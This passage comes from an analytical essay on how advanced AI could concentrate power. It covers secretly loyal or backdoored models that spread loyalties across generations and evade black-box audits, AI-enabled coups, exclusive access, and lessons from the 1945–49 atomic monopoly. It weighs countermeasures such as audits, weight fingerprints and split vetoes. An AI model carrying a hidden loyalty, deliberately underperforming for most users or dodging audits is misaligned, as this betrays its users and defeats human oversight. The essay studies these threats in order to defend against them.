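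| Secret loyalty: a system appears to serve its institution but serves someone else | Most likely an executive at a leading developer, but possibly an official, a senior employee or a foreign power | Everyone who relies on the system, including its apparent owner | Demand audits, buy from several suppliers, or infiltrate the training team |
| Exclusive access: a few people have far stronger AI than anyone else | Executives or senior officials | Other branches of government, rival firms, colleagues without access, other states | Demand oversight or equal access, leak the secret, or seize the developer first |

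Open loyalty can arise without a plot. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a developer replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to follow ethical limits as well, but managers persuade the company that these would harm productivity. The system will later carry out legal but unethical orders, which might include giving the next model a secret loyalty. In another scenario, an army hurriedly buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict. The robots might follow illegal orders from the head of state, which human subordinates have often refused.

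Engineers at a developer can threaten to resign while the company needs them, but this threat weakens as AI takes over more jobs. This is the commitment problem again, inside a single firm, and it gives employees a reason to confront the company early, when the danger still looks hypothetical.

A secret loyalty could spread from one generation of AI to the next. A chief executive might first replace the developers with obedient AI systems, then order those systems to make their successors secretly loyal. Each generation would pass the loyalty on until a later one designed or controlled military equipment. If an army tested only the finished equipment, it would be testing years too late, and the system might be able to hide the loyalty.

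The people a hidden loyalty would threaten may not know whether the model has one. A board member who suspects the chief executive of inserting one can't find out by watching the model's ordinary behaviour, and the leading developer may be the only organisation with the expertise to investigate further. A suspicious faction will want its own people in the training team. But anyone well placed to look for a hidden loyalty may also be well placed to insert one, so each side has reason to distrust the other's inspectors.

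Exclusive access is dangerous even if no army or ministry uses AI. Developers have good safety reasons to keep the most dangerous capabilities from the public, and later perhaps from most of their own employees, but their leaders may exempt themselves from these restrictions. Once AI does the research, few other people may need access. The leaders could then use AI to plan a political takeover, build weapons in secret or hack any autonomous military systems.

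*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that hacking an automated army can give the attacker control of it. Most weapons only let an attacker destroy the enemy's forces. Automation therefore makes capture more attractive relative to sabotage.

Late oversight can set off the takeover it is meant to prevent. In another of Forethought's fictional scenarios, a company with a near-monopoly on advanced AI builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the robots make tiny drones that neutralise military and political leaders. A government that expects this has a reason to act while the company is still weak. The prospect of early action, in turn, gives the chief executive a reason to hide the company's progress.

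Each risk factor makes the others easier to bring about. Obedient AI researchers can insert secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the best AI makes those loyalties harder for outsiders to detect. A secretly loyal system can deliberately work worse for everyone except one person, which gives that person exclusive access in practice. Rivals may therefore have reason to fight hard for even a minor post if it gives them one factor they can use to bring about the others.

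### One central project or several

Some Western strategists want to merge the leading developers into a single project. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, mergers usually make a race safer. In the contest model, they can increase total spending on the struggle for control. Suppose two developers are worth 40 each and two factions compete for control of each one. Every faction spends 10, for a total of 40. If the developers merge into a project worth 80 and all four factions compete for it, each spends 15, for a total of 60. If the merged project is worth 100 because no other developer is left to constrain it, the total rises to 75. If the merger left only two factions, the total would be 40 for a project worth 80 or 50 for one worth 100, so the effect of a merger on spending depends heavily on how far it also settles who is in charge.

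Hadshar and Davidson weigh the wider case for and against a merger in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A single project would have no Western competitors to race, although teams inside it might still compete. Regulation could also slow several companies without merging them. Competition has some safety benefits too, because companies look for faults in each other's systems and may publish safety research to appear more responsible than their competitors.

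Pooling American computing power in one project might lengthen the US lead over China and leave time for a pause before superintelligence. But China might respond by merging its own projects, blockading Taiwan or trying harder to steal the weights. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause at the crucial moment.

A single project would have fewer systems to defend and better access to government protection, but it would also attract earlier and more serious attacks. Hadshar and Davidson think its model weights would be harder to steal but more tempting. They expect merging projects to do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has both the skill and a strong motive.

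The main worry about a single AI project is the loss of checks. Separate developers have the expertise to expose one another's misconduct and a commercial reason to sell access to their best systems. Rules could require a single project to share access, but it would face no market penalty for dropping them. An army that bought all its AI from this project would also have no independent supplier whose systems could monitor the project's.

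Hadshar and Davidson find it very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad, but they tentatively guess that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. That guess is reasonable if several developers would check one another, but weaker if they all need the same government's permission to release their models, because a faction that captured the government would then have influence over all of them.

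Rising costs may reduce the number of developers even without a planned merger. In 2023 Howard thought an organisation could train its own model for about $100 million, which any large company could afford. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027. As building a rival system becomes more expensive, capturing an existing one looks more attractive.

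If several governments ran an AI project jointly, the foreign partners would be additional factions in the contest, each with a reason to stop any of the others from taking over. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores such a project, though the group published it as work in progress and doesn't plan to take it much further.

### Why an attempt at capture might fail

A chief executive who plotted a coup would have to get past the board, regulators, customers, courts and employees. Forethought expects strong pressure for AI systems to obey the law, especially in government, and for armies to be cautious about giving weapons full autonomy. But it fears leaders will demand exceptions in a crisis, or when a foreign rival seems about to get ahead.

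Almost nobody wants a handful of people to control everything, but everyone else may still fail to unite against an attempt. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that researches careers and global problems, Hadshar says people may not understand what is happening in time, because technology could change too quickly or powerful people could deliberately spread confusion. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls for an explanation of why the means of correction would fail. Hadshar offers one, but so far it is a conjecture.

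The experiments Sheremeta reviews are mildly encouraging about the majority's chances. Each member of a group can save effort by leaving the fight to the others, yet larger groups usually beat smaller ones, even when theory predicts the opposite. But the participants know they are in a contest, and Hadshar worries that the public might not realize it is in one.

Hiding a loyalty is also difficult. Forethought concedes that inserting one into a prominent model would currently take a lot of technical work, and that colleagues would probably notice. Detection methods should also improve. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that a narrowly targeted loyalty can escape auditors who test a model only from the outside, but an executive would still have to insert it without alerting the staff. The objection therefore remains strong for companies where many people work on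 training, though it will weaken if AI systems replace them.

Exclusive access may not last, either. If competitors catch up within months, controlling the leading developer is worth less and factions will spend less to win it. Forethought argues that a lead of a few months could mean an enormous gap in capability once AI speeds up its own development. A one-year lead makes the leader twice as capable as its follower if capability doubles every year, but 16 times as capable if it doubles every three months. This argument fails if theft or copying shortens the lead as fast as progress accelerates.

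### Making control less worth capturing

Safeguards can make a developer harder to capture or reduce what a faction gains by capturing it. Rules trained into an AI system reduce the gain. Forethought wants AI systems to follow the law, refuse to insert secret loyalties and alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup. Suppose control is worth 100 to each of two factions, and 80 of that comes from using the AI against other people. If the system reliably refused such uses, control would be worth 20, and each faction would spend 5 on the contest instead of 25. If the winner had an even chance of removing the refusals, control would be worth 60 and each would spend 15.

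Audits should therefore cover the whole training process as well as the model's answers. Forethought recommends giving auditors access to the model's internal workings, its training data and, ideally, the training code and its revision history. Different human teams should handle different stages of development, and security should be strong enough to stop even the chief executive from tampering with the model. Developers could also compute a digital fingerprint of the weights right after training and store it in several places, so that later changes to the weights can be detected. None of this helps if the model already had the loyalty when the fingerprint was computed, or if the auditors rely on AI that already has it.

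Rules also need an interpreter, who may become a new target for capture. In a constitutional crisis, two authorities might each claim that the law was on their side. Developers could train AI systems to accept a committee's rulings, but then whoever controlled the committee would control the systems. Forethought notes that a supreme court can't seize power this way today, because the army would be unlikely to support a baseless ruling.

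Sharing access to the AI reduces how much a faction loses if it is defeated, so factions have less to fight over. If the winner gets 100 and the loser keeps access worth 40, they are fighting over the difference of 60, and each spends 15 on the contest. Forethought proposes making AI for general strategy and planning public where possible, sharing AI research abilities with employees and auditors, and giving hacking abilities first to people who secure critical systems. It wouldn't share military abilities widely, because terrorists or hostile states might get them, but would have several government bodies supervise their development and use.

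A promise of access gives users little protection if whoever next controls the developer can withdraw it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes running a developer's model on secure devices held by another state. The state could use the model privately and the developer couldn't cut off its access, but the safeguards would stay in place and the state wouldn't see the weights. If allied customers had been using such devices, the order of June 2026 might not have left them without service. A faction that captured the developer would also have less power over foreign users.

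Separated powers make capture harder. Suppose a faction would gain 100 from using AI against its opponents but needs the approval of two independent offices, and its opponents spend 25 on each office. If the faction also spends 25 on each, it has a one-half chance of winning each office and a one-quarter chance of winning both. It would spend 50 for an expected gain of 25. Any smaller amount would also exceed the expected gain, so the faction does best not to try. If it needed only one office, it could spend 25 for an expected gain of 50.

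Forethought applies this idea to armed forces, arguing that no single person should be able to command enough AI systems to carry out a coup. Large operations could require approval from several officials, and an army could buy systems from several suppliers and fit them with simple off-switches. Contracts could let both the government and the developer veto especially dangerous uses. Hardware guarantees could ensure that any large new training run needs approval from several governments.

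Dividing vetoes between offices makes capture harder only if the offices are independent. A president who appoints both officials has to win only one contest to control both vetoes. Similarly, if two weapons makers design their products with the same developer's AI, and that AI has a hidden loyalty, both may pass it on to their weapons. Vetoes also slow decisions, which gives leaders an excuse to suspend them in a war.

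A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought argues that the safeguards would still help, because many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. People who don't yet know who will control advanced AI also share an interest in limiting what whoever does can do with it. A faction that expects to win loses that interest, so the limits are easier to agree on while the outcome is still uncertain.

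## How far the American atomic monopoly of 1945–49 is a guide

From August 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. This is probably the closest precedent for one state controlling a technology that its rivals thought could decide a war. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the period a rare moment when influential people in the state with the monopoly seriously considered giving it up.

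### A race against a stalled project

The monopoly began with a mistaken belief among scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, that they were racing Germany. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the project, told Arjun Makhijani that the scientists never worried about a Japanese bomb, only about what Werner Heisenberg and other Germans were doing. But the Germans had concluded before 1943 that an attempt to build a bomb would probably fail, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. They continued their research but never turned it into a large industrial programme.

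The American project began out of fear of Germany but continued after that fear had gone. Rotblat left once it was clear that there would be no German bomb, and few of his colleagues followed him. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans tested their bomb in July. Some of the physicists had worried since 1942 that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Their calculations made this look very unlikely, but Stafford and colleagues note that the worry lasted until the test. By then the rival that had made the risk seem worth taking had been defeated, although the war with Japan had given the bomb another use.

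### Imitation by an enemy and by an ally

The Soviet Union had a bomb project before Hiroshima and turned it into a crash programme afterwards. Stalin saw the atomic bombing as an anti-Soviet act that upset the balance of power, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*. He decided to copy the American method. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had come to the Manhattan Project from Britain, passed its secrets to Moscow. The Soviet secret police also printed 30,000 translated copies of a report the US government had published on how the bomb was made.

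A rival that badly wants to catch up can afford more than the leader expects. American officials thought that the Soviet Union, ruined by war, could not afford an atomic programme. One historian estimates that the Soviet programme cost more than the Manhattan Project. Even so, a rough calculation that Zaidi and Dafoe credit to Carl Shulman puts the entire cost of the Manhattan Project at about 7% of Soviet output in 1946.

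Britain also imitated the United States. It had paused its own project to join the American one as a junior partner, then resumed its own work after Hiroshima. When Truman learned of a secret wartime agreement to cooperate with Britain on atomic development, he ignored it. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964.

It is harder to say how much of this the monopoly caused. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate in the 1946 negotiations, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb. If he was right, the monopoly made the Soviet Union hurry to build a bomb it would have sought anyway.

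### What secrecy did to both fear and confidence

Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, controlled who knew what about the bomb. He went from building factories to shaping intelligence and foreign policy, partly because he could tell critics that they hadn't seen the secret evidence. From November 1945 he usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. That estimate depended on a secret American effort to corner the world's uranium, which he said controlled 97% of output. The effort didn't stop the Soviet Union from getting the ore it needed, but few people could question the estimate because few knew about the effort.

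In September 1944 two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, advised that other countries could catch up within four years, but secrecy rules prevented them from arguing this openly against Groves. *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*, however, lists Bush alongside Groves as expecting it to take about twenty years. The Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima.

Unlike the overconfident officials, the public was too afraid. In October 1947 about 60% of Americans surveyed thought the Soviet Union was already making bombs in quantity, when it had none. The armed forces also misjudged the American stockpile. A war plan of January 1946 required 196 bombs, including reserves, to attack 17 Soviet cities, but at the end of that year the country had about seven.

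The bomb also led to a struggle inside the United States over whether the military or civilians should control it. News of Soviet atomic spies in February 1946, which Groves may have leaked, helped advocates of military control and weakened support for an international agreement. The historian Barton Bernstein found that American scientists put far more effort that year into the domestic fight than into studying their government's plans for international control. As in the contest model, control of information gave one side an advantage that its opponents could not easily match.

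### Why Washington did not strike

Several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. According to the military historian Gian Gentile, the idea of preventive war became widespread, though leaders often only hinted at it because striking first went against a powerful American ideal. Civilians could be blunter, and in 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum requiring the Soviet Union to accept international control or have its atomic plants bombed by the United States. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, though sympathetic to pacifism, also wanted the United States to threaten war.

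The Truman administration did not follow this advice. The public was tired of war, and planners expected the Soviet army to occupy much of Europe for at least a year if fighting began. The United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and its intelligence services could not reliably say where the Soviet atomic plants were. Many officials also hoped to contain Soviet expansion with alliances and economic aid.

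The matter did not seem urgent either. One war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956, and some policymakers opposed a programme to detect Soviet nuclear tests. Zaidi and Dafoe think that credible news of Soviet progress could have triggered a war. American support for a preventive war did grow appreciably after 1950, but by then the monopoly had ended.

The case therefore doesn't contradict the argument that a leader about to lose its advantage has a strong reason to attack. The American government held back partly because it didn't know how soon it would lose its advantage and because 13 bombs gave it far less than the 95% chance of victory in the earlier example. The controller of an advanced AI system might have better intelligence about its rivals and stronger weapons.

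The monopoly was also less useful in diplomacy than some had hoped. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, took a hard line until he saw that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with Moscow. He then adopted a plan for international control.

### Who would give up what first

The most detailed American plan was the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946, drafted largely by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Under the plan, a United Nations authority would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. It would spread these plants among several countries, so that no state would be left helpless if the arrangement collapsed. The plan was meant to solve the commitment problem without relying on promises.

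The plan also relied on "denaturing", a way of treating nuclear fuel to make it useless for bombs. Other scientists soon criticised this as impractical, and Groves agreed. Proposals to enforce a treaty through AI chips carry a similar risk, since an agreement that depends on an untested technical fix may fail if the fix does.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had chosen to lead the negotiations, presented a harsher version in June. He told the United Nations that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). The Baruch Plan would have punished violators swiftly, removed the Security Council veto in atomic matters and begun with a survey of Soviet resources. The United States would have given up its bombs only in the last stage. Gromyko's counterproposal would have required states to destroy all atomic weapons first, within three months, and to punish violations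 under their own laws.

Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch's plan asked it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington could also have located the plants that an American preventive attack would need to hit.

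Baruch made the veto his main issue, although it mattered little. As Wallace noted, if a state broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they liked, including by going to war. In December 1946, ten countries voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which the others understood as a veto. By then both superpowers were negotiating largely for propaganda.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin wanted his own bomb, many American officials wanted to keep theirs, and the two countries were quarrelling over Europe and Iran. Any one of these might have prevented an agreement, so it is hard to say which obstacle a treaty on AI would most need to overcome.

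### The limits of a single case

The atomic case shows that a monopoly can spur imitation, that secrecy can distort a government's view of its rival, and that a monopolist may neither attack nor give up its lead. A single case can't show how often these things happen. One historian has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, more accommodating successors might have come to power. The same monopoly could then have ended in a deal. The monopoly also came just as a wartime alliance was breaking up, so its effects are hard to separate from those of growing hostility. Historians also know less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

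Zaidi and Dafoe recommend studying how officials formed their beliefs and made their choices, and putting less weight on the outcome. Read that way, the case is good evidence that leaders misjudge a technological race, but much weaker evidence that a monopoly will end peacefully.

The atomic monopoly also offers almost no evidence about whether a rival will sabotage a leader. The standoff that MAIM's supporters predict depends on abilities that Stalin lacked. The Soviet Union had no bomber fleet that could reach the American atomic plants, and there were no computer networks that a spy could attack from abroad.

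### Counting bombs and estimating AI

Inspectors can count bombs and a nuclear test is hard to hide, but AI capability has no comparable unit to count and produces no explosion to detect. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are so closely connected that inspectors would need access to a state's economic and military secrets to verify a limit. *The Manhattan Trap*, however, expects superintelligence to come from a project clearly distinct from civilian AI. So far the leading systems have come from companies that also sell AI to the public, which fits Vaynman and Volpe's view better.

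Yet this difference was smaller in the 1940s than it became later. The Soviet government could not count American bombs, and Truman himself was shocked in 1947 to learn how few there were. Both sides guessed at the other's capabilities, and their guesses depended on how much they respected the other. The Allies, who admired German physics, had overestimated the German bomb project. Officials in Washington joked that the Russians couldn't deliver a bomb in a suitcase because they didn't know how to make a suitcase, and they underestimated the Soviet project.

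Poor measurement will therefore push a rival towards racing and spying if it believes the controller is highly capable, and towards waiting if it doesn't. It also makes sabotage less attractive, because the saboteur can't easily tell whether an attack is necessary or has worked.

### Stolen designs and stolen weights

Fuchs could give Moscow a method but not uranium or factories. In 1946 the Soviet Union was still struggling to build its first experimental reactor and to separate uranium on a large scale. Stafford and colleagues contrast stolen weapon designs, which are useless without materials and manufacturing, with the stolen code of a cyberweapon, which is the weapon itself. Model weights are closer to the code. A thief needs many chips to run them, but can skip the research and training that produced them and run as many copies as its chips allow.

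This difference gives rivals a strong incentive for theft and makes them less likely to sabotage a project whose results they hope to steal. But a state that copies weights gets a finished model without necessarily learning how to make the next one, so it may have to steal again with each generation. The Soviet Union did not have this problem with Fuchs's information, because once it had learned to make bombs, it could make more of them and improve them. A state that stole a model would escape this dependence if the model were good enough at AI research to design its own successor.

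Computing power is AI's closest equivalent to uranium, and a leader may try to keep it from rivals, as Groves tried to do with ore. The United States tightened restrictions on chip sales to China in 2022. Denial may work better with chips, because many countries have uranium but very few can make the most advanced chips. If denial works, theft becomes less useful to a rival, and sabotage or bargaining becomes more attractive. Groves's mistake about ore is a reason not to rely on denial for long.

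### Leads that shrink and leads that grow

Fifty bombs don't help a country build the fifty-first. AI systems can already help to build their successors, so an AI lead may compound.

Suppose a leader builds 20 bombs a year, and a rival starts four years later and works at the same rate. After five years the leader has 100 bombs and the rival 20, a ratio of five to one. After ten years the ratio is 200 to 120, and after twenty it is 400 to 320. The rival is still four years behind, but its disadvantage matters less and less. Now suppose each side has an AI system whose capability doubles every year. A rival four years behind faces a ratio of 16 to 1 after five years, and the same ratio after ten or twenty. If better AI also shortens the time between doublings, the ratio grows.

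A state that is behind in atomic bombs can wait for some time, but one that is behind in a technology whose gains compound has a reason to race, steal or sabotage early. A rival too far behind to catch up may bargain or give up instead. Compounding can also help a thief, because a stolen model that speeds up research will speed up the thief's research too.

Nuclear weapons also have a point of diminishing returns. Zaidi and Dafoe note that once a state can retaliate after any attack, more warheads add little to its security, and they see no obvious equivalent for AI. If there is none, a rival that has nearly caught up still cannot safely stop, which prolongs the race. Fearon's argument that nuclear deterrence would survive AI implies that states with well-protected arsenals can already stop safely.

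### Weapons with aims, and their private owners

The designers of the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, but they did not have to worry that it would pursue aims they never intended, as an advanced AI system might. This risk makes winning the race less valuable and makes a stolen system dangerous to the thief too. A rival that takes the risk seriously has less reason to race or steal, and more reason to bargain or, if talks fail, to sabotage a project that could harm everyone. But the risk is easier to dismiss than the bomb's, because Hiroshima showed everyone what the bomb could do, while the evidence for the danger from AI is still largely theoretical. A sceptical rival may therefore see no reason to slow down.

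Governments paid for and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, when its economic value was unclear, whereas AI developers are mostly companies with customers. Zaidi and Dafoe expect these companies to keep advancing the technology whatever governments do. Competing companies therefore have commercial reasons to race even when their governments are on good terms. But customers may prefer to wait and buy access if they trust the supplier to keep selling.

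Companies can also join a bargain. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and firms, which would keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI through common standards such as watermarks or separate hardware. Firms that complied could charge governments more and sell in markets closed to others. Stalin had no comparable group of companies to bargain with in 1946. He also couldn't buy a stake in the Manhattan Project, whereas a rival today can try to gain influence over an AI developer through its investors, suppliers or board.

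## Where analogies with dictators, coups and empires fail for AI systems

A human ruler cannot collect every tax or guard every door himself, so he depends on people who might abandon him. Much of what political scientists know about how dictators fall concerns this dependence. Opponents bribe a dictator's ministers, win over his officers, form alliances against him or wait for him to die. A controller whose officials, soldiers and advisers are AI systems may be much less vulnerable to these tactics, provided the systems are loyal.

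### Supporters who must be paid

According to selectorate theory, leaders survive by keeping the right people satisfied. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2020) defines the *selectorate* as the people with an institutional say in choosing the leader, and the *winning coalition* as the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. A speaker in Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* describes the resulting strategy of giving coalition members just enough that they wouldn't be better off defecting to a rival.

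Suppose a leader has a budget of 100 and needs the support of 20 people out of a selectorate of 100. A challenger who took over could pay 20 supporters 5 each. If a defector has a 20 in 100 chance of being among them, defecting is worth 1 on average. The leader can therefore keep all 20 supporters for a little over 20 in total and spend the rest as he likes. If he needed 50 supporters, he would have to pay about 50 in total. As the coalition grows, policies that benefit everyone become a cheaper way to please it than private rewards, so Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect leaders with large coalitions to put more emphasis on effective policy.

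If AI systems took over the work of 15 of the 20 supporters, the leader's bill would fall to about 5. A rival would have more reason to bribe the remaining five, but the leader would have 95 left to outbid the rival. If AI did all 20 jobs, the leader would have no supporters to pay. The systems need chips and electricity, but a rival can't win them over by offering more unless they want these things for themselves.

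The public also loses influence. Leaders threatened by revolution may suppress freedom of assembly and information so that revolutionaries can't organise, or provide more public goods to appease them (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*). The choice depends partly on where the government gets its revenue. A ruler who taxes workers loses income if repression damages the economy, whereas one who lives off AI-run factories can repress people without losing much income. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of states and economies without any plot, because voting and consumer choice become weaker constraints as AI gradually replaces human labour and thinking.

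No one who controls an AI system can yet do without other people's help. AI developers still need engineers, investors, chip makers and power companies, and any of these groups could refuse to cooperate.

### Guards strong enough to rebel

An army that can protect a ruler can also overthrow him, which political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. Between 1945 and 2002, coups accounted for more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships, according to research that McMahon and Slantchev (2015) cite in *The Guardianship Dilemma*. But McMahon and Slantchev think the usual account of the dilemma overlooks that a general who seizes power inherits the ruler's enemies, and gains nothing if those enemies then defeat him.

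In their model, a general of ordinary competence with m units of military resources beats an opponent who has k units with probability m/(m + k). The ruler's own defences count as one unit. Suppose the general has three units, so a coup would succeed 75% of the time. Ruling is worth 1 to him, serving the ruler is worth 0.4, and he loses 0.2 by attempting a coup. He gets the value of ruling or serving only if he also beats the external enemy.

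| Enemy's strength | Chance of beating the enemy | Value of staying loyal | Value of attempting a coup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost none | 100% | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 75% | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 9 | 25% | 0.10 | −0.01 |

In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a general rebels if the enemy is weak but not if it is strong. They show that a ruler who knows the enemy's strength can always choose rewards and limits that keep the general loyal, though this sometimes makes the army less effective. The danger arises when the general knows more about the enemy's strength than the ruler does. For example, if a ruler expects an enemy of strength 3 and gives the general three units, but the general knows the enemy's strength is only 1, the general will rebel.

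Guards can also betray a ruler by failing to defend him against an uprising. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact and so have little reason to save the ruler.

The analogy with a dictator's guards assumes that the guards have ambitions or interests of their own. An AI system that only wanted to carry out its controller's orders would neither rebel nor stand aside, so the controller could make it as strong as he liked. If its loyalty began to weaken, he could retrain it or restore an earlier version. Rivals who see a ruler purge his officers learn that he feels insecure, but they might never find out that a controller had retrained his AI system.

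### Officers who watch one another

Many coups succeed although most of the army never wanted them. In *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh treats a coup as a coordination game in which officers try to end up on the same side. He drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. Plotters were much more likely to succeed if they could appear to be in control and certain to win. As The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains, people on the ground find it hard to tell whether a coup will succeed, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous.

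For instance, an officer might gain 2 by joining a coup that succeeds, lose 10 by joining one that fails, and gain nothing by staying out. He joins only if he thinks the chance of success is above 10/12, or about 83%. A convincing radio broadcast can raise every officer's estimate above that threshold, even if none of them changes his opinion of the ruler. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes another tactic from the book, in which the plotters gather the senior commanders, announce that everyone present supports the coup, and wait for nobody to object. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could prevail by such methods.

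AI soldiers that follow a fixed chain of command don't need to guess who will win, so neither a broadcast nor a crowd in the streets would make them change sides. The struggle to control them takes place earlier, when somebody decides whom they will obey. Davidson notes that American soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution, but he thinks current law might allow military robots to be programmed simply to follow the president.

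Requiring AI systems to stay neutral would not solve the problem. Davidson thinks 10% of an army's AI systems could carry out a coup if they were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. The neutral systems would stand aside like the hesitant officers, but a broadcast could not persuade them to fight.

Rulers who seize power still need people to run the country. Davidson recalls that military rulers in Ghana handed power back to a more democratic government after widespread dissatisfaction. If AI systems could replace uncooperative officials and workers, such rulers would have less reason to give way.

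### Waiting for the ruler to die

Rivals who can't remove a dictator can sometimes outlive him, and his death may start a contest among possible successors. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman report conflicting evidence on how much this matters. Bryan Caplan has argued that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and Communist China. But Anders Sandberg's analysis indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if ageing were eliminated.

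How much longer a ruler would stay in power without ageing depends on what else threatens him. Suppose that in any year opponents have a 7% chance of overthrowing a dictator, and old age has a 3% chance of ending his rule. He would last ten years on average. Without ageing, he would last about 14. If loyal AI guards stopped his opponents but he still aged, he would last about 33. If both dangers disappeared, nothing inside the country would end his rule.

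AI might help extend a ruler's life by accelerating medical research. Even if the ruler died, AI systems could continue to carry out his wishes. Forethought suggests that an institution could store its founders' goals in an AI system, or perhaps in a digital copy of a human mind, and start a fresh copy whenever a difficult question arose. The copy would have only the information needed to judge the question, and its values would have had little opportunity to change.

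*Lock-in* occurs when an important feature of the long-term future goes from being notably uncertain to having only a few likely outcomes. Forethought argues that an institution with loyal AI systems and uncontested military and economic dominance could preserve its values for at least millions of years. Finnveden and his co-authors claim that this is feasible, but not that it is likely. They are confident that information can survive that long, but less sure that AI systems' values would stay the same as the systems learned about a changing world.

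The fall of past regimes is weak evidence that a future one must fall. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years because other states defeated it. An AI system's controller who had no serious external enemies, did not rely on human guards and did not need to appoint a successor would avoid several of the usual causes of collapse.

### Coalitions against an empire

An empire that threatens its neighbours gives them a reason to combine against it, as European states repeatedly did against Napoleon. Political scientists call this *balancing*. This tendency is often weak, because each state would prefer the others to do the fighting. An empire's subjects may also join in. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded it.

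Balancing doesn't depend on disloyalty inside the empire, so loyal AI soldiers don't prevent it. It depends mainly on whether the weaker states can combine their strength. Three neighbours with 40 divisions each together outnumber an empire with 100. But three AI systems that each fail at a task won't necessarily succeed together after their owners form an alliance. The allies can pool chips, data and researchers to train a better system, but this takes time, and a leader whose AI speeds up its own development may be further ahead when they finish.

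The allies also have to agree that the threat is serious. AI capabilities are difficult to compare, so one government may want to act years before another.

Empires have also struggled to find enough soldiers and officials to hold distant provinces. AI administrators could ease that shortage, since a controller could make more copies as long as it had chips to run them. Local people would be as resentful as before, but the empire would depend less on their cooperation. The allies' best leverage might be control over goods that AI cannot yet replace, such as advanced chips from a country outside the controller's reach.

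### What rivals lose, and when

Human governments leak because many people know what they are doing. If 100 people know about a secret plan and each has a 2% chance of revealing it in a given year, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. If AI systems do the work and only five people know, the chance is about 10%. Elsner (2024), in *The state as a model for AI control and alignment*, warns that computing could destabilise the international order by reducing the number of decision-makers behind a state's actions. Neighbouring states would have fewer people from whom to learn its plans, and there would be fewer people who might talk its leader out of an attack.

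Rivals inside the country could lose even more. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, a forum post, describes a scenario in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, develops the first superintelligence and the head of the training programme decides to seize power. The system could defeat any troops the president sent to capture the data centres, and DARPA could refuse an order from Congress to surrender control. This would work only if the programme head had a superintelligence loyal to him before anyone stopped him.

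A rival that relies on defectors, informants or a mutiny therefore has to act before AI replaces the staff, as do worried employees and foreign states that want to recruit spies.

Controllers may also have reasons to hurry. Forethought suggests that AI could accelerate technological and political change so much that human leaders would face a great deal of turmoil in a single year. To keep power for their natural lifetimes, they might have to make their institutions far more stable than today's. They could do this gradually, perhaps aiming first for a few decades of stability and later for centuries. There might then be no clear moment when lock-in happened, so rivals would have no obvious time to act, and those who feared it most would have a reason to move before it seemed close.

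Losing insiders also makes an attempt less likely to succeed. Weak rivals may therefore give up, or bargain for whatever the controller will still offer. The pressure to act early should be strongest for rivals who have useful insiders now and expect to lose them.

Rivals that stole an AI adviser's weights could gain a new kind of informant, because they could question copies of the adviser. Forethought imagines testers learning a person's motives by holding thousands of conversations with digital copies of that person, some in stressful conditions and some in relaxed ones. Questioning copies of the adviser in much the same way would show rivals how it tended to respond to threats or offers, but not what the controller had told it since the theft.

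### When the guard is not loyal

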